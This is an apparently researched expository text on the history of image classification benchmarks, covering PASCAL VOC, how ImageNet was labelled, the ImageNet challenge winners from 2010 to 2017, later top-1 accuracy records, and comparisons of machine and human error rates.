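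The best systems of 2007 used a visual version of the bag of words. A program measured the edges in many small patches of an image, matched each patch to the nearest entry in a vocabulary of typical patches, and counted how often each "visual word" occurred. It then fed these counts to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples by the widest possible gap, to answer the yes-or-no question. The 2009 winners described each patch by several visual words instead of one. The 2010 winners added the output of a detector that searched the image for the object itself. In 2012 a team led by the National University of Singapore also divided classes into subtypes, such as different kinds of chair. The team's AP ranged from 57.8% for potted plants to 97.3% for aeroplanes, with a mean of 82.2%.

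From 2009 the organisers kept the old images and added new ones, so they could score every entry from 2009 to 2012 on the 2009 test set. They charted the results without listing the numbers. The best AP rose for all 20 classes, though not in every year. Training images increased from 7,054 in 2009 to 11,540 in 2012, so the rise wasn't due to better methods alone. But the training set stayed the same between 2011 and 2012, and the 2012 winner still beat the 2011 winning entries on 19 of the 20 classes.

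Some of this skill may have come from recognizing backgrounds. Systems were good at judging whether a photograph contained a boat but poor at locating it, and Everingham and colleagues suspect that the systems had learned to look for water. After the last contest, researchers improved the VOC scores further with convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet.

### How ImageNet got its labels

VOC's trained annotators drew a box around every object during joint sessions of three to five days. Labeling thousands of classes required a different approach. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took their class list from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It contains around 80,000 noun meanings and links each to broader ones, so "husky" links to "working dog", then "dog", and so on up to "mammal". The team wanted 500 to 1,000 images for most of these meanings.

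For each meaning, the team sent WordNet's synonyms to several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the team also searched for combinations such as "whippet dog" and for translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. These searches produced more than 10,000 candidate images per class on average. Only about one in ten web image search results shows the thing searched for, so people had to pick out the correct images.

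Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did that work. They saw a definition and a set of candidate images, and marked the images that contained the object. Several workers judged each image, and the number of votes needed depended on the class. The team first collected at least ten votes per image for a sample of images, and used them to calculate how reliable a given set of votes was. Two "yes" votes gave 97% confidence that an image showed a cat, but three gave only 90% confidence that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining image until it passed a set level of confidence.

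By 2009 ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 classes. An independent group checked 80 of the classes and found that 99.7% of the images were in the right class. According to Hardt and Recht, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries eventually helped label the images.

The team also tested whether ImageNet's images were more varied than Caltech-101's. It averaged all the images in a class, pixel by pixel, and measured the file size of the compressed average. Varied images average to a grey blur, which compresses to a smaller file. For the four animals compared, including elephants and pandas, ImageNet's averages were blurrier than Caltech-101's. Caltech-256 was about as varied as ImageNet.

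The first ImageNet challenge, in 2010, used part of this collection. VOC had 19,737 images and 20 classes that year, while the new challenge had 1,461,406 images and 1,000 classes. That was 74 times as many images and 50 times as many classes, so the new challenge also had more images per class on average. The organisers picked classes at random from ImageNet, removed obscure ones, and made sure that no class contained another.

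The organisers changed the list of classes between years. In 2011 they replaced 321 classes, among them "New Zealand beach", because entrants also had to mark where the object was. In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, whereas VOC has a single class for "dog". Russakovsky and colleagues count only 639 classes that appeared in every challenge from 2010 to 2014. The 2010 and 2011 results therefore come from partly different tests than the later ones, even though every test had a thousand classes.

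### Ten thousand classes in 2010

The same group also tested the methods of the time on nearly everything ImageNet then contained. *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2010) used nine million images, half for training and half for testing, with an average of 450 training images per class. The group repeated the experiment on smaller subsets.

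| Class set | Classes | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fungi | 134 | 0.75% |
| Hoofed mammals | 183 | 0.55% |
| Caltech-256 classes that ImageNet also has | 200 | 0.5% |
| Random classes (three selections) | 200 | 0.5% |
| Vehicles | 262 | 0.38% |
| Random classes | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| All classes with no narrower class below them | 7,404 | 0.014% |
| All classes with more than 200 images | 10,184 | 0.01% |

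They compared four methods, all based on hand-designed features. Two were nearest-neighbour classifiers, one using a summary of the whole scene and the other using visual-word counts. The other two trained a support vector machine for each class to separate it from the rest, and chose the class with the highest score. One of these used visual-word counts for the whole image, and the other, the spatial pyramid, also counted the words in each region.

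Computing time limited the choice of methods. Training one support vector machine on plain counts took an hour on one processor, so training 10,000 took more than a year of processor time. Training the same number with the spatial pyramid took six years. Even on a cluster of 66 computers, one run of all the experiments took weeks.

The best accuracy fell from 34% on 200 random classes to 6.4% on 10,184. Deng and colleagues describe this as roughly a halving for every tenfold increase in the number of classes, though the two end points imply a somewhat steeper fall, by a factor of 2.7. Both rates are much slower than the tenfold drop for random guessing. The 34% was 68 times the chance level, and the 6.4% was about 650 times. By that measure the classifiers did better on the larger class set, although their error rate rose from 66% to 93.6%.

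Part of the decline comes from overlapping labels. The 10,184 classes include both broad classes and narrower classes within them. If a picture is labeled "sailboat", a system that answers "catamaran" gets no credit, even when the boat is a catamaran.

The ranking of the methods also changed. Support vector machines using plain visual-word counts clearly beat both nearest-neighbour methods on 200 classes, but the nearest-neighbour methods were 11% to 16% more accurate in relative terms on 7,404 and 10,184 classes. Their lead was only about half a percentage point, but that was still well above the expected random variation of 0.1 points.

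Most of the support vector machines still separated their own class from the others about as well as before, but accuracy fell because the system had to choose the highest score among so many. Suppose that each wrong class had a 0.1% chance of outscoring the right one, independently of the others. The right class would then have the highest score 82% of the time against 199 wrong classes, but only 0.06% of the time against 7,403. Real accuracy fell far less than this, because most wrong classes have almost no chance of outscoring the right one. A German shepherd may get a high score from the classifier for huskies, but almost never from the one for dishrags.

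Deng and colleagues used WordNet's hierarchy to measure how closely related the classes in a set were. They defined the distance between two classes as the number of steps in the longest path down from the narrowest class containing both. For a sailboat and any aircraft, that class is "craft", which gives a distance of 6. Accuracy was lower on sets with a smaller average distance between classes. On the 134 fungi, it was less than a third of the accuracy on 200 random classes, even though there were fewer labels to choose from. The same class sets were easy or hard for all four methods.

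That comparison used only seven sets of classes, but the mistakes on the 7,404 classes fit the same pattern. Classifiers mostly confused animals with other animals and man-made objects with other man-made objects, and the same was true within smaller branches of WordNet. This is surprising, because WordNet is based on linguists' ideas about meaning rather than on appearance. The hierarchy doesn't always match appearance, though. For example, tuna as a fish and tuna as a food are far apart in it. The Caltech classes were about as distantly related as random ones, and about as easy to classify, so good results on Caltech-256 were weak evidence that a method could tell similar things apart.

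### A better score on the same classes

Within a year, Sánchez and Perronnin (2011), in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, reached 16.7% accuracy on the 10,184 classes. Like the earlier team, they trained on half of the images in the same ImageNet release and averaged accuracy over classes. The two teams may have divided the images differently, but with about 4.5 million test images, the sampling error is only around 0.02 percentage points, so the scores can be compared directly. Accuracy rose by a factor of 2.6, while the error rate fell by only 11%, from 93.6% to 83.3%. When nearly all answers are wrong, a ratio of accuracies shows progress more clearly than a ratio of error rates.

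The gain came from describing the images in more detail. Besides assigning patches to visual words, Sánchez and Perronnin's program recorded how the patches differed from the typical example of each word. This took about 131,000 numbers per image, compared with 21,000 for the earlier spatial pyramid. To fit these descriptions in memory, the two researchers compressed them and unpacked them one at a time during training.

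ImageNet had grown to 14.2 million images in 21,841 classes by August 2014. Scores on that version belong in a separate series because it has more than twice as many classes as the 2010 experiment, which would probably make the same accuracy harder to reach.

### What changes with the class set

An experiment by Sánchez and Perronnin separates the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of examples, which the comparison of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 could not do. They divided the 1,000 classes of the 2010 ImageNet challenge into groups of ten, trained classifiers on each group, and got an average top-5 accuracy of 98.2%. With the same training images for each class, the same method scored 46.2% when it had to choose among all 1,000 classes.

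The top-5 error rose 30-fold, from 1.8% to 53.8%. The lower chance level accounts for a factor of two, since the top-5 error of random guessing rose from 50% to 99.5%. The remaining factor of 15 comes from the added classes that can be mistaken for the correct one.

The number of classes also affects how large an improvement looks. With a much simpler description of the images, accuracy was 97.5% on ten classes and 32.7% on 1,000. The detailed description added 0.7 points on ten classes and 13.5 on 1,000, and Sánchez and Perronnin concluded that detail matters more on large datasets. But the detailed description removed a smaller share of the mistakes on 1,000 classes (20%) than on ten (28%).

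How much harder a benchmark becomes with more classes depends largely on how similar those classes are. *Learning Multiple Categories on Deep Convolution Networks* (2018) describes an experiment with several categories from ImageNet, each containing a number of classes. One network trained on all the categories together did almost as well as the average of separate networks that each learned a single category. Adding unrelated classes apparently does little to reduce a convolutional network's performance. Adding 90 breeds of dog makes the task harder because the breeds are easy to confuse with one another.

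The number of training examples matters even when the classes stay the same. Sánchez and Perronnin trained classifiers for 18 of the VOC classes on photographs from Flickr groups and tested them on VOC's 2007 images. The mean AP rose from 39.9% with 100 training images per class to 55.7% with all the photographs, an average of about 50,000 per class.

The scoring rule can make as large a difference. Sánchez and Perronnin's best system for the 2010 ImageNet challenge had a top-1 accuracy of 54.3% and a top-5 accuracy of 74.3% on the same images. VOC's 82.2% for 2012 is a mean AP, so it can't be compared with either figure. Deng and colleagues also tried a rule that penalizes mistakes between less closely related classes more heavily. The penalty was 16 points for calling a whipsnake a sundial and 3 for calling it a ribbon snake, while both mistakes count equally in ordinary accuracy.

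The number of classes alone isn't enough to convert a score on one set of classes into a score on another. On random classes, accuracy roughly halved with every tenfold increase in the number of classes. Starting from 34% on 200 classes, that pattern would give about 38% on 134, but the classifiers scored below 12% on the 134 fungi. The ranking of methods can also change, as it did when nearest neighbours overtook support vector machines. A score on 20 or 200 classes therefore can't replace a test on the thousand classes that a developer cares about.

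## ImageNet with a thousand classes, 2010 to 2019

The ImageNet challenge ran every year from 2010 to 2017 and tested systems on a thousand classes. Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much, so each image has only one label. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also shows an apple, a system has no way to determine which to name. Top-5 error allows five guesses, so the system can name both. The organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, at first also calculated top-1 error and a score that penalised mistakes between unrelated classes more heavily. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 they used only top-5 error.

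The table lists the winners among the entries that used only the contest's own training images.

| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error | Fall from previous year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs America and two universities | 28.2% | – | Hand-designed features, support vector machine |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 9% | More detailed hand-designed features |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | 36% | Convolutional network (AlexNet) |
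| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% | Several larger convolutional networks |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | 43% | Deeper network (GoogLeNet) |
| 2015 | Microsoft Research | 3.57% | 46% | Residual networks with up to 152 layers |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 16% | Combination of existing network designs |
| 2017 | Momenta and University of Oxford | 2.25% | 25% | Networks with channel weighting (SENet) |

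ImageNet's official results pages confirm the last three figures. The winning entry's error was 3.567% in 2015, 2.991% in 2016 and 2.251% in 2017. On 100,000 test images, that is 3,567, 2,991 and 2,251 mistakes.

When errors are this low, rounding affects the calculated falls. The organisers' closing slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), show the same three errors as 3.6%, 3% and 2.3%, with falls of 16.7% and 23.3%. The unrounded scores give falls of 16.1% and 24.7%.

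### Which scores belong in the series

The test had 321 new classes in 2011 and 90 new dog breeds in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still treat the years as comparable because the scale stayed the same, with 1,000 classes and between 1.23 and 1.28 million training images. Scale alone is a weak argument, since the new classes could have been harder to tell apart than the old ones.

The evidence for 2011 is better. Sánchez and Perronnin's method had a top-5 error of 25.7% on the 2010 classes, and their team at Xerox won the 2011 contest using the same approach, with an error of 25.8%. The new classes therefore seem to have been about as hard as the old ones, though the settings may have differed. The Xerox team entered again in 2012, and its error rose slightly to 27.1%. The dog breeds may therefore have made the test a little harder, in which case the table understates the improvement in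 2012.

The classes and test images then stayed the same through 2014, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. The organisers gave a total of 1,431,167 images for 2012, and Park and colleagues' slides give the same total for 2017.

Copies of this series often give 15.3% for 2012 and 11.2% for 2013. The winning teams got these scores with entries that used additional training data. The Toronto team added images from the full ImageNet collection in 2012, and Clarifai used outside data in 2013. A chart script that the programmer germank (2018) posted on GitHub combines both scores with the ordinary winning scores for 2011 and 2014, without noting the difference. In that version, the error falls by 41% in 2012 instead of 36%, and by 41% in 2014 instead of 43%.

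From 2014 the contest had a separate track for entries that used outside data, but the data helped them little. The best of these entries in 2014 had an error of 11.4%, far behind the 6.7% Google achieved without it. In 2017 a team from the National University of Singapore and the company Qihoo 360 added outside images, including about 33,000 that it had collected itself. Its error fell from 2.740% to 2.713%, a difference of 27 test images.

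### From hand-designed features to AlexNet

The 2010 winners used a variant of visual words and a support vector machine, much like the PASCAL VOC winners of the time. The Xerox team came second that year with an error of 33.6%, then won in 2011 with its more detailed descriptions.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. It took in the colour values of the pixels and learned all its filters from the labelled images. It had eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights, almost 50 for every training image, so it could easily have memorised the training set. Dropout reduced that risk, and graphics processors made it practical to train a network of this size.

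AlexNet had an error of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features. The runner-up did no better than the 2011 winner, so the whole improvement in the record came from AlexNet.

Other researchers quickly adopted the method. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and most used convolutional networks. Nine teams beat AlexNet's score. The winner, Clarifai, averaged the predictions of several large networks. It had chosen their designs with the help of a technique that shows which patterns in an image activate a network's filters.

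### Deeper networks and residual connections

Google's GoogLeNet, which won in 2014, had 22 layers. At each stage it applied filters of several sizes side by side, so it could pick up small and large patterns at once. Extra layers first condensed the signals passed to the larger filters, which kept computation manageable as the network grew. The University of Oxford's VGG network, a simpler design with up to 19 layers, came second with an error of 7.3%.

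Adding more layers to such networks eventually made them worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that a plain network with 34 layers had a higher top-1 error on the ImageNet validation images than one with 18. The deeper network also made more mistakes on its training images, so overfitting couldn't explain the difference.

The result was surprising because the deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one by copying its 18 layers and having the other 16 pass on their input unchanged. Training didn't produce a solution that good. Such trouble often arises because the signals used to adjust the weights fade as they pass through many layers, but He and colleagues checked these signals and found that they hadn't faded. Training for three times as long didn't solve the problem.

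Their solution was to add a shortcut around every few layers. If *x* is the input to a block of layers and *F*(*x*) is what those layers compute, the block's output is

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*.

The layers now only have to learn the difference between the desired output and the input. When a block should leave its input unchanged, training can push the weights in *F* towards zero, which is easier than learning to reproduce *x* through several layers.

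| Layers | Top-1 error, plain network | Top-1 error, with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

These shortcuts add no weights, so the networks being compared are the same size. They made almost no difference at 18 layers but reduced error by 3.5 points at 34 layers. With them, Microsoft's team could train a 152-layer network, which still needed less computation than VGG's 19-layer network (11.3 billion operations per image, against 19.6 billion).

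Google nearly matched the winning 2015 score without residual connections. Its entry, ReCeption, was a successor to GoogLeNet and had an error of 3.581%. Microsoft's winning entry made only 14 fewer mistakes on the 100,000 test images.

### The last two contests

The 2016 winner, Trimps-Soushen, came from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. The team's summary, which the blogger umbum reposted in *ILSVRC2016 Hikvision팀과 Trimps-Soushen팀의 기법*, describes a combination of four known types of network, including residual networks and descendants of GoogLeNet. ResNeXt, which finished second with 40 more mistakes than the winner, introduced a new design that split each residual block into several parallel paths. Ten teams that year beat the score that had won in 2015.

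The 2017 winners added a way for a network to adjust its filters' signals to the image as a whole. Each filter in a convolutional network produces a map, called a channel, that shows how strongly the filter responds at each position. A filter sees only a small region at a time. Hu, Shen and Sun (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, added a unit that works in three steps:

1. It averages each channel over all positions, which gives one number per channel.
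2. Two small layers turn these numbers into a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel.
3. It multiplies each channel by its weight, so channels that matter less for this image become weaker.

Hu and colleagues tested the unit by adding it to existing networks and training each version in the same way.

| Network | Top-5 error without the unit | Top-5 error with the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network, 50 layers | 7.48% | 6.62% |
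| Residual network, 101 layers | 6.52% | 6.07% |
| Residual network, 152 layers | 6.34% | 5.73% |

With the channel-weighting units, which increased its computation by less than 0.3%, the 50-layer network nearly matched the ordinary 101-layer one. The units reduced top-5 error by 7% to 12% in these three tests. The winning contest error fell by 25% from 2016 to 2017, so the units probably account for less than half of that improvement. Better training settings also helped, as shown by the better scores that Hu and colleagues got than He and colleagues from the same residual networks without the units. For the 152-layer network, the top-5 error was 6.34% instead of 6.7%.

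Contest error rates are lower than those of single networks because teams average the outputs of several networks, often over several enlarged or cropped versions of each image. The 152-layer network from He and colleagues had a top-5 error of 6.7% when given one version of each validation image. Their contest entry, which combined several networks and image sizes, had a top-5 error of 3.57% on the test images. The 6.7% figure is therefore the better guide to what a single network could do in a product.

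In July 2017 the organisers held a workshop to mark the last of the competitions (ImageNet, 2017). According to a news item on the 2017 contest page, Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, would host the challenges from then on.

### Close finishes and difficult classes

Until 2014 each winner had a clear lead. Russakovsky and colleagues measured the uncertainty in each entry's score with the bootstrap, as Keysers had done for MNIST. For each entry, they drew new test sets at random from the original at least 20,000 times and took the range that contained 99.9% of the scores.

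| Year | Winner's error, 99.9% interval | Runner-up's error, 99.9% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.04% to 16.80% | 25.71% to 26.65% |
| 2013 | 11.41% to 12.08% | 12.60% to 13.30% |
| 2014 | 6.40% to 6.92% | 7.05% to 7.60% |

None of the pairs overlap. The binomial formula gives the same interval for the 2014 winner, as it should when each image counts separately.

The 2015 result was effectively a tie. Microsoft led by 14 images, and the standard error of the difference between two separately reported scores was about 80. Even if the two entries were compared image by image, the lead would be significant at the 95% level only if one entry was right and the other wrong on no more than about 50 images. That is very unlikely for two independently built systems that each missed more than 3,500. The 2016 lead of 40 images was also within the margin of error for separate scores. In 2017 the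 winner led by 230 images, more than three standard errors.

Accuracy also varied widely between classes. For each class, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best score by any entry from 2012 to 2014. On this measure, 121 of the thousand classes reached 100% accuracy, while the hardest reached 59%. The easy classes included red foxes and stingrays, and the hard ones included hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants. The average across classes was 94.6%, somewhat higher than any single entry's average, because different entries did best on different classes.

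These figures are imprecise because each class had only 100 test images. The standard error for the hardest class is about five percentage points, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The figures also overstate performance, because picking the best of many entries favours lucky ones.

Averages over groups of classes are more reliable. Accuracy was 97.0% for natural objects and 92.8% for man-made ones, so the error rate for man-made objects was more than twice as high. Objects without any surface texture were harder to classify than those with some. An object's size in the picture mattered surprisingly little.

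Systems recognised very large things, such as mosques and steel arch bridges, 96.4% of the time. When they also had to mark where the object was, their accuracy was 73.4%, the lowest of any size group. Russakovsky and colleagues conclude that these classes tend to have distinctive backgrounds, which help a system choose the label without finding the object. Everingham and colleagues had already suspected that water helped systems recognise boats in the PASCAL VOC contest.

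### An uneven pace

From 2010 to 2017, the winning error fell by a factor of 12.5. The halving time is

7 × ln 2 / ln(28.2 / 2.25) ≈ 1.9 years.

That average combines very different periods.

| Period | Change in winning top-5 error | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2011 | 28.2% to 25.8% | 8 years |
| 2011 to 2012 | 25.8% to 16.4% | 1.5 years |
| 2012 to 2015 | 16.4% to 3.57% | 1.4 years |
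| 2015 to 2017 | 3.57% to 2.25% | 3.0 years |
| 2012 to 2017, same classes throughout | 16.4% to 2.25% | 1.7 years |

A forecaster who extended the 2010–2011 trend would have predicted an error of about 20% in 2014, but the actual figure was 6.7%. Extending the 2012–2015 trend would have overestimated progress, giving 1.3% for 2017 instead of 2.25%. The contest had eight annual results, and a single new method could change the apparent trend.

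The winning error fell more slowly after 2015, but the cause is less clear. Many of the remaining mistakes were on ambiguous images, and by 2015 the winning error was below the 5.1% often quoted for people. The number of entries doesn't explain the slowdown. According to Park and colleagues, entries rose from 157 in 2015 to a peak of 172 in 2016, then fell to 115 in 2017.

### Top-1 accuracy and outside images

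As top-5 errors became small, researchers paid more attention to top-1 accuracy, which they usually measured on the contest's validation images. The table covers only single networks, not groups of networks whose predictions were averaged.

| Date | Network | Outside training images | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | None | 59.3% |
| 2014 | VGG | None | 75.6% |
| December 2015 | Residual network, 152 layers | None | 80.6% |
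| September 2017 | SENet | None | 82.7% |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101 | 940 million from Instagram | 85.4% |
| November 2019 | EfficientNet-B8 | None | 85.5% |
| November 2019 | EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million without labels | 87.4% |
| December 2019 | BiT-L | 300 million | 87.5% |

Top-1 error fell much more slowly than top-5 error, so a forecast based on one can't be applied to the other. Between AlexNet and the 152-layer residual network, single-network top-5 error fell by a factor of four, from 18.2% to 4.5%, while top-1 error only halved, from 40.7% to 19.4%. A better network often moves the recorded label from sixth place to second, which removes a top-5 mistake but not a top-1 mistake. When a photograph shows two objects, even a perfect system has to guess which one was labeled. Without outside images, the halving time for top-1 error from 2012 to the end of 2019 was nearly five years.

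The comparison changed in 2018, when Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues trained a network to predict the hashtags on 940 million Instagram photographs and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet (*Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*). They chose hashtags that matched ImageNet's classes, so many of the photographs showed the same kinds of object. The network saw more than 700 times as many outside images as ImageNet's training set contains.

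Images from outside ImageNet could improve accuracy even without labels. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained a "teacher" network on ImageNet and used it to label 300 million other images. They then trained a larger "student" network on both sets, with distorted images and dropout to make the task harder, and used the student as the next teacher. EfficientNet-L2 reached 87.4% with this method.

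*Big Transfer* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) measured how much the additional data contributed by pretraining the same 152-layer design on three collections and testing each version on ImageNet. Accuracy was 81.3% with ImageNet's own 1.28 million training images, 85.4% with 14 million images from the full ImageNet collection, and 87.5% with 300 million images from a private Google dataset. Since the design didn't change, the increase of 6.2 points, which removed a third of the mistakes, came from the data and the longer training that went with it.

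Better methods could replace some of that data. Xie, Tan and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B8 on both the original images and versions altered slightly to mislead it (*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, 2019). It reached 85.5% without any outside images, just above the Instagram-trained network of 2018. At the end of 2019, the best scores with and without outside images were about two points apart. Most researchers outside Google could not repeat BiT-L's training because Google did not release the 300 million images.

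### ImageNet accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's annual report on AI, observed that performance was "starting to flatten" on some of the largest vision benchmarks and that researchers needed harder ones. But ImageNet's top-1 record kept rising for a while. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) reached 91.0% in *CoCa*, with a network pretrained on several billion images, many paired with text from the web. The error had fallen from 12.5% to 9.0% in about two and a half years, a halving time of roughly five years.

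By 2025 researchers were using ImageNet mainly to check general-purpose vision networks. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network on 1.7 billion images without any labels, then froze it and trained only a simple linear classifier on ImageNet's labels. The resulting system reached 88.4%, higher than every pre-2020 ImageNet score in the table above. CoCa scored higher still, but its developers had fine-tuned their entire network on ImageNet.

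Top-1 accuracy for the strongest vision networks has therefore stayed close to 90% in the 2020s, and differences of a point or two are now weak evidence of which network is better. Birchfield's textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), written with an AI model, covers the contest in its chapter "Classic Architectures".

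## Machines against people on ImageNet

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, February 2015), a Microsoft paper, was the first to claim that machines had overtaken people on ImageNet. Its networks had a top-5 error of 4.94%, compared with 5.1% for people. The human figure comes from one person, who labelled 1,500 images.

### One annotator and 1,500 images

Andrej Karpathy, who writes on his website that people jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet", had earlier tested himself on CIFAR-10. He took the ImageNet test after GoogLeNet won the 2014 contest with an error of 6.7%, because he thought the figure would mean little without a human score to compare it with.

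People make mistakes on ImageNet even though people supplied the labels. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, explains that taking the test is much harder than labeling the pictures was. The workers who built the dataset only had to confirm whether a picture showed, say, a Border terrier, while a person taking the test has to find the right label among a thousand.

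Russakovsky and colleagues describe the experiment's web page, which showed one test image beside a list of all thousand classes, with related classes next to each other and 13 example photographs for each. The annotator could scroll through the list or search it, then chose five classes. This took about a minute per image on average, though many images took only moments and a breed of dog or a species of monkey could take several minutes.

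People without practice found the task extremely difficult, mainly because they didn't know which labels existed. Two annotators therefore practised on validation images before labelling the test images.

| | Karpathy | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images labelled | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

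The second annotator's images were no harder than average for GoogLeNet, so bad luck with the images probably doesn't explain the 12.0% error rate. In nearly half of the mistakes, the annotator never considered the correct class. Without those mistakes, the error rate would have been about 6%. Lack of practice probably explains much of the gap between the two people, but they may also have differed in patience or knowledge of animals.

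In 2014, a practised person, Karpathy, was better than the best machine, GoogLeNet, at classifying ImageNet images. Russakovsky and colleagues compared the two error rates and got a one-sided p-value of 0.022, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a lead at least this large for Karpathy would occur about 2% of the time. Their calculation treats the scores as separate samples, but the published counts also allow a paired comparison. Karpathy was right and GoogLeNet wrong on 72 images, and the reverse was true on 46. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this favourable to Karpathy would occur about 1% of the time.

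Karpathy made 76 mistakes on 1,500 images, an error rate of 5.1%. The standard error is 0.57 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 6.2%. As with his CIFAR-10 score, the interval doesn't account for differences between people, which the second annotator's score suggests are much larger than the sampling error.

### Dog breeds, sunglasses and unknown labels

Russakovsky and colleagues also went through the mistakes on the 1,500 images and sorted them by cause. The table leaves out various rarer causes.

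| Cause | Karpathy's 76 mistakes | GoogLeNet's 102 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related classes, such as dog breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Not knowing that the label existed | 18 | – |
| Too few example photographs of the class | 4 | – |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changes colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, sculpture, toy or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |
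| Wrong recorded label | about 5 | about 5 |

GoogLeNet missed objects such as sunglasses on a standing person or an ant on a flower stem. A person can identify such objects from their surroundings and can guess, for instance, that a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand belong to a quill. Most of Karpathy's errors came from not knowing things that few people know or need to know, such as how to tell one terrier from another and which thousand categories were on the list.

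He could therefore have avoided much of his error. If he had known every label on the list and got those 18 images right, his error would have been 3.9%. His own optimistic estimate, which left out his "silly errors", was about 3%.

The two annotators also made mostly different mistakes. Both labelled the same 204 images, and both missed the recorded label on only five. The researchers judged the recorded label to be wrong in two of those five cases. Counting an image as correct if either person got it right gives an error of 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same images. This scoring is generous to the pair because it gives them up to ten guesses per image instead of five. The 2.4% figure is also very uncertain because it is based on only five mistakes, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to almost 6%.

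### Which system passed 5.1% first

Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft were the first to publish a score below 5.1%. Google followed the same month with *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced a way of rescaling the signals between layers during training. The paper cites the Microsoft score and reports a slightly lower one.

| Date | System | Top-5 error | Compared with Karpathy's interval (4.0% to 6.2%) |
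|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | Above |
| Early 2015 | Baidu | 5.98% | Inside |
| February 2015 | Microsoft, networks with learned rectifiers | 4.94% | Inside |
| February 2015 | Google, networks with batch normalization | 4.82% | Inside |
| December 2015 | Microsoft, residual networks | 3.57% | Below |

Microsoft's February lead over Karpathy amounts to about two images in a sample of 1,500, so its system had roughly matched him. Baidu's slightly earlier system was already too close to him to tell which was more accurate. The residual networks' error was 1.5 percentage points lower than his, or 2.6 standard errors, so by the end of 2015 the best machine was very probably more accurate than Karpathy had been in 2014.

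Even then, the comparison was between one person and several networks, because all three winning scores in the table from February 2015 onwards came from averaging six networks. Microsoft's best single network in February had an error of 5.71% on the validation images, which is worse than Karpathy's score. In December, He and colleagues reported an error of 4.49% for a single residual network, which is better than his score but well inside his interval.

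Microsoft announced in February that its system had surpassed people's ability to classify the objects in the ImageNet challenge. But Kaiming He and colleagues wrote in the paper that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognise easily. Their system classified every test image correctly in 113 of the thousand classes, but it missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. Part of its advantage came from classes such as the coucal, which most people would recognise only as a bird.

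### How long machines took to cross the human range

Karpathy's score is a poor guide to how well people do without practice. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives a rough figure for such people in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Five people, all staff or their friends, took the test using the interface Karpathy put online. Their top-5 accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. They had no time limit and were not a random sample.

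AI Impacts took the median as the level of an untrained person and Karpathy's score as the level of a trained one. AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012 and a residual network passed the trained level in 2015, so machines took three years to cross the range. AI Impacts estimated that machines had needed more than 14 years to reach the untrained level, counting from LeNet in 1998.

The 14 years that machines spent below the human range depend on the choice of starting point. Counting from Bledsoe's character reader of 1959 would give more than 50 years, and counting from the first ImageNet contest in 2010 would give two. If the count starts in 2010, machines spent less time below the human range than inside it, but from either earlier date they spent far more. None of these dates is obviously right, because LeNet read digits and could not have attempted the ImageNet test, while the 2010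 systems built on decades of earlier work.

The three-year figure depends on which people mark the two ends of the range, but not on the starting point. The table compares several people who could mark those ends with the contest winners that used no outside images.

| Human score | Top-5 error | First winner with a lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the five untrained people | 26% | 2011 (25.8%) |
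| Median of the five | 19% | 2012 (16.4%) |
| Second annotator, after 100 practice images | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| Best of the five | 11% | 2014 (6.7%) |
| Karpathy, after 500 practice images | 5.1% | 2015 (3.57%) |
| Karpathy without careless mistakes (his estimate) | about 3% | 2016 (2.99%) |
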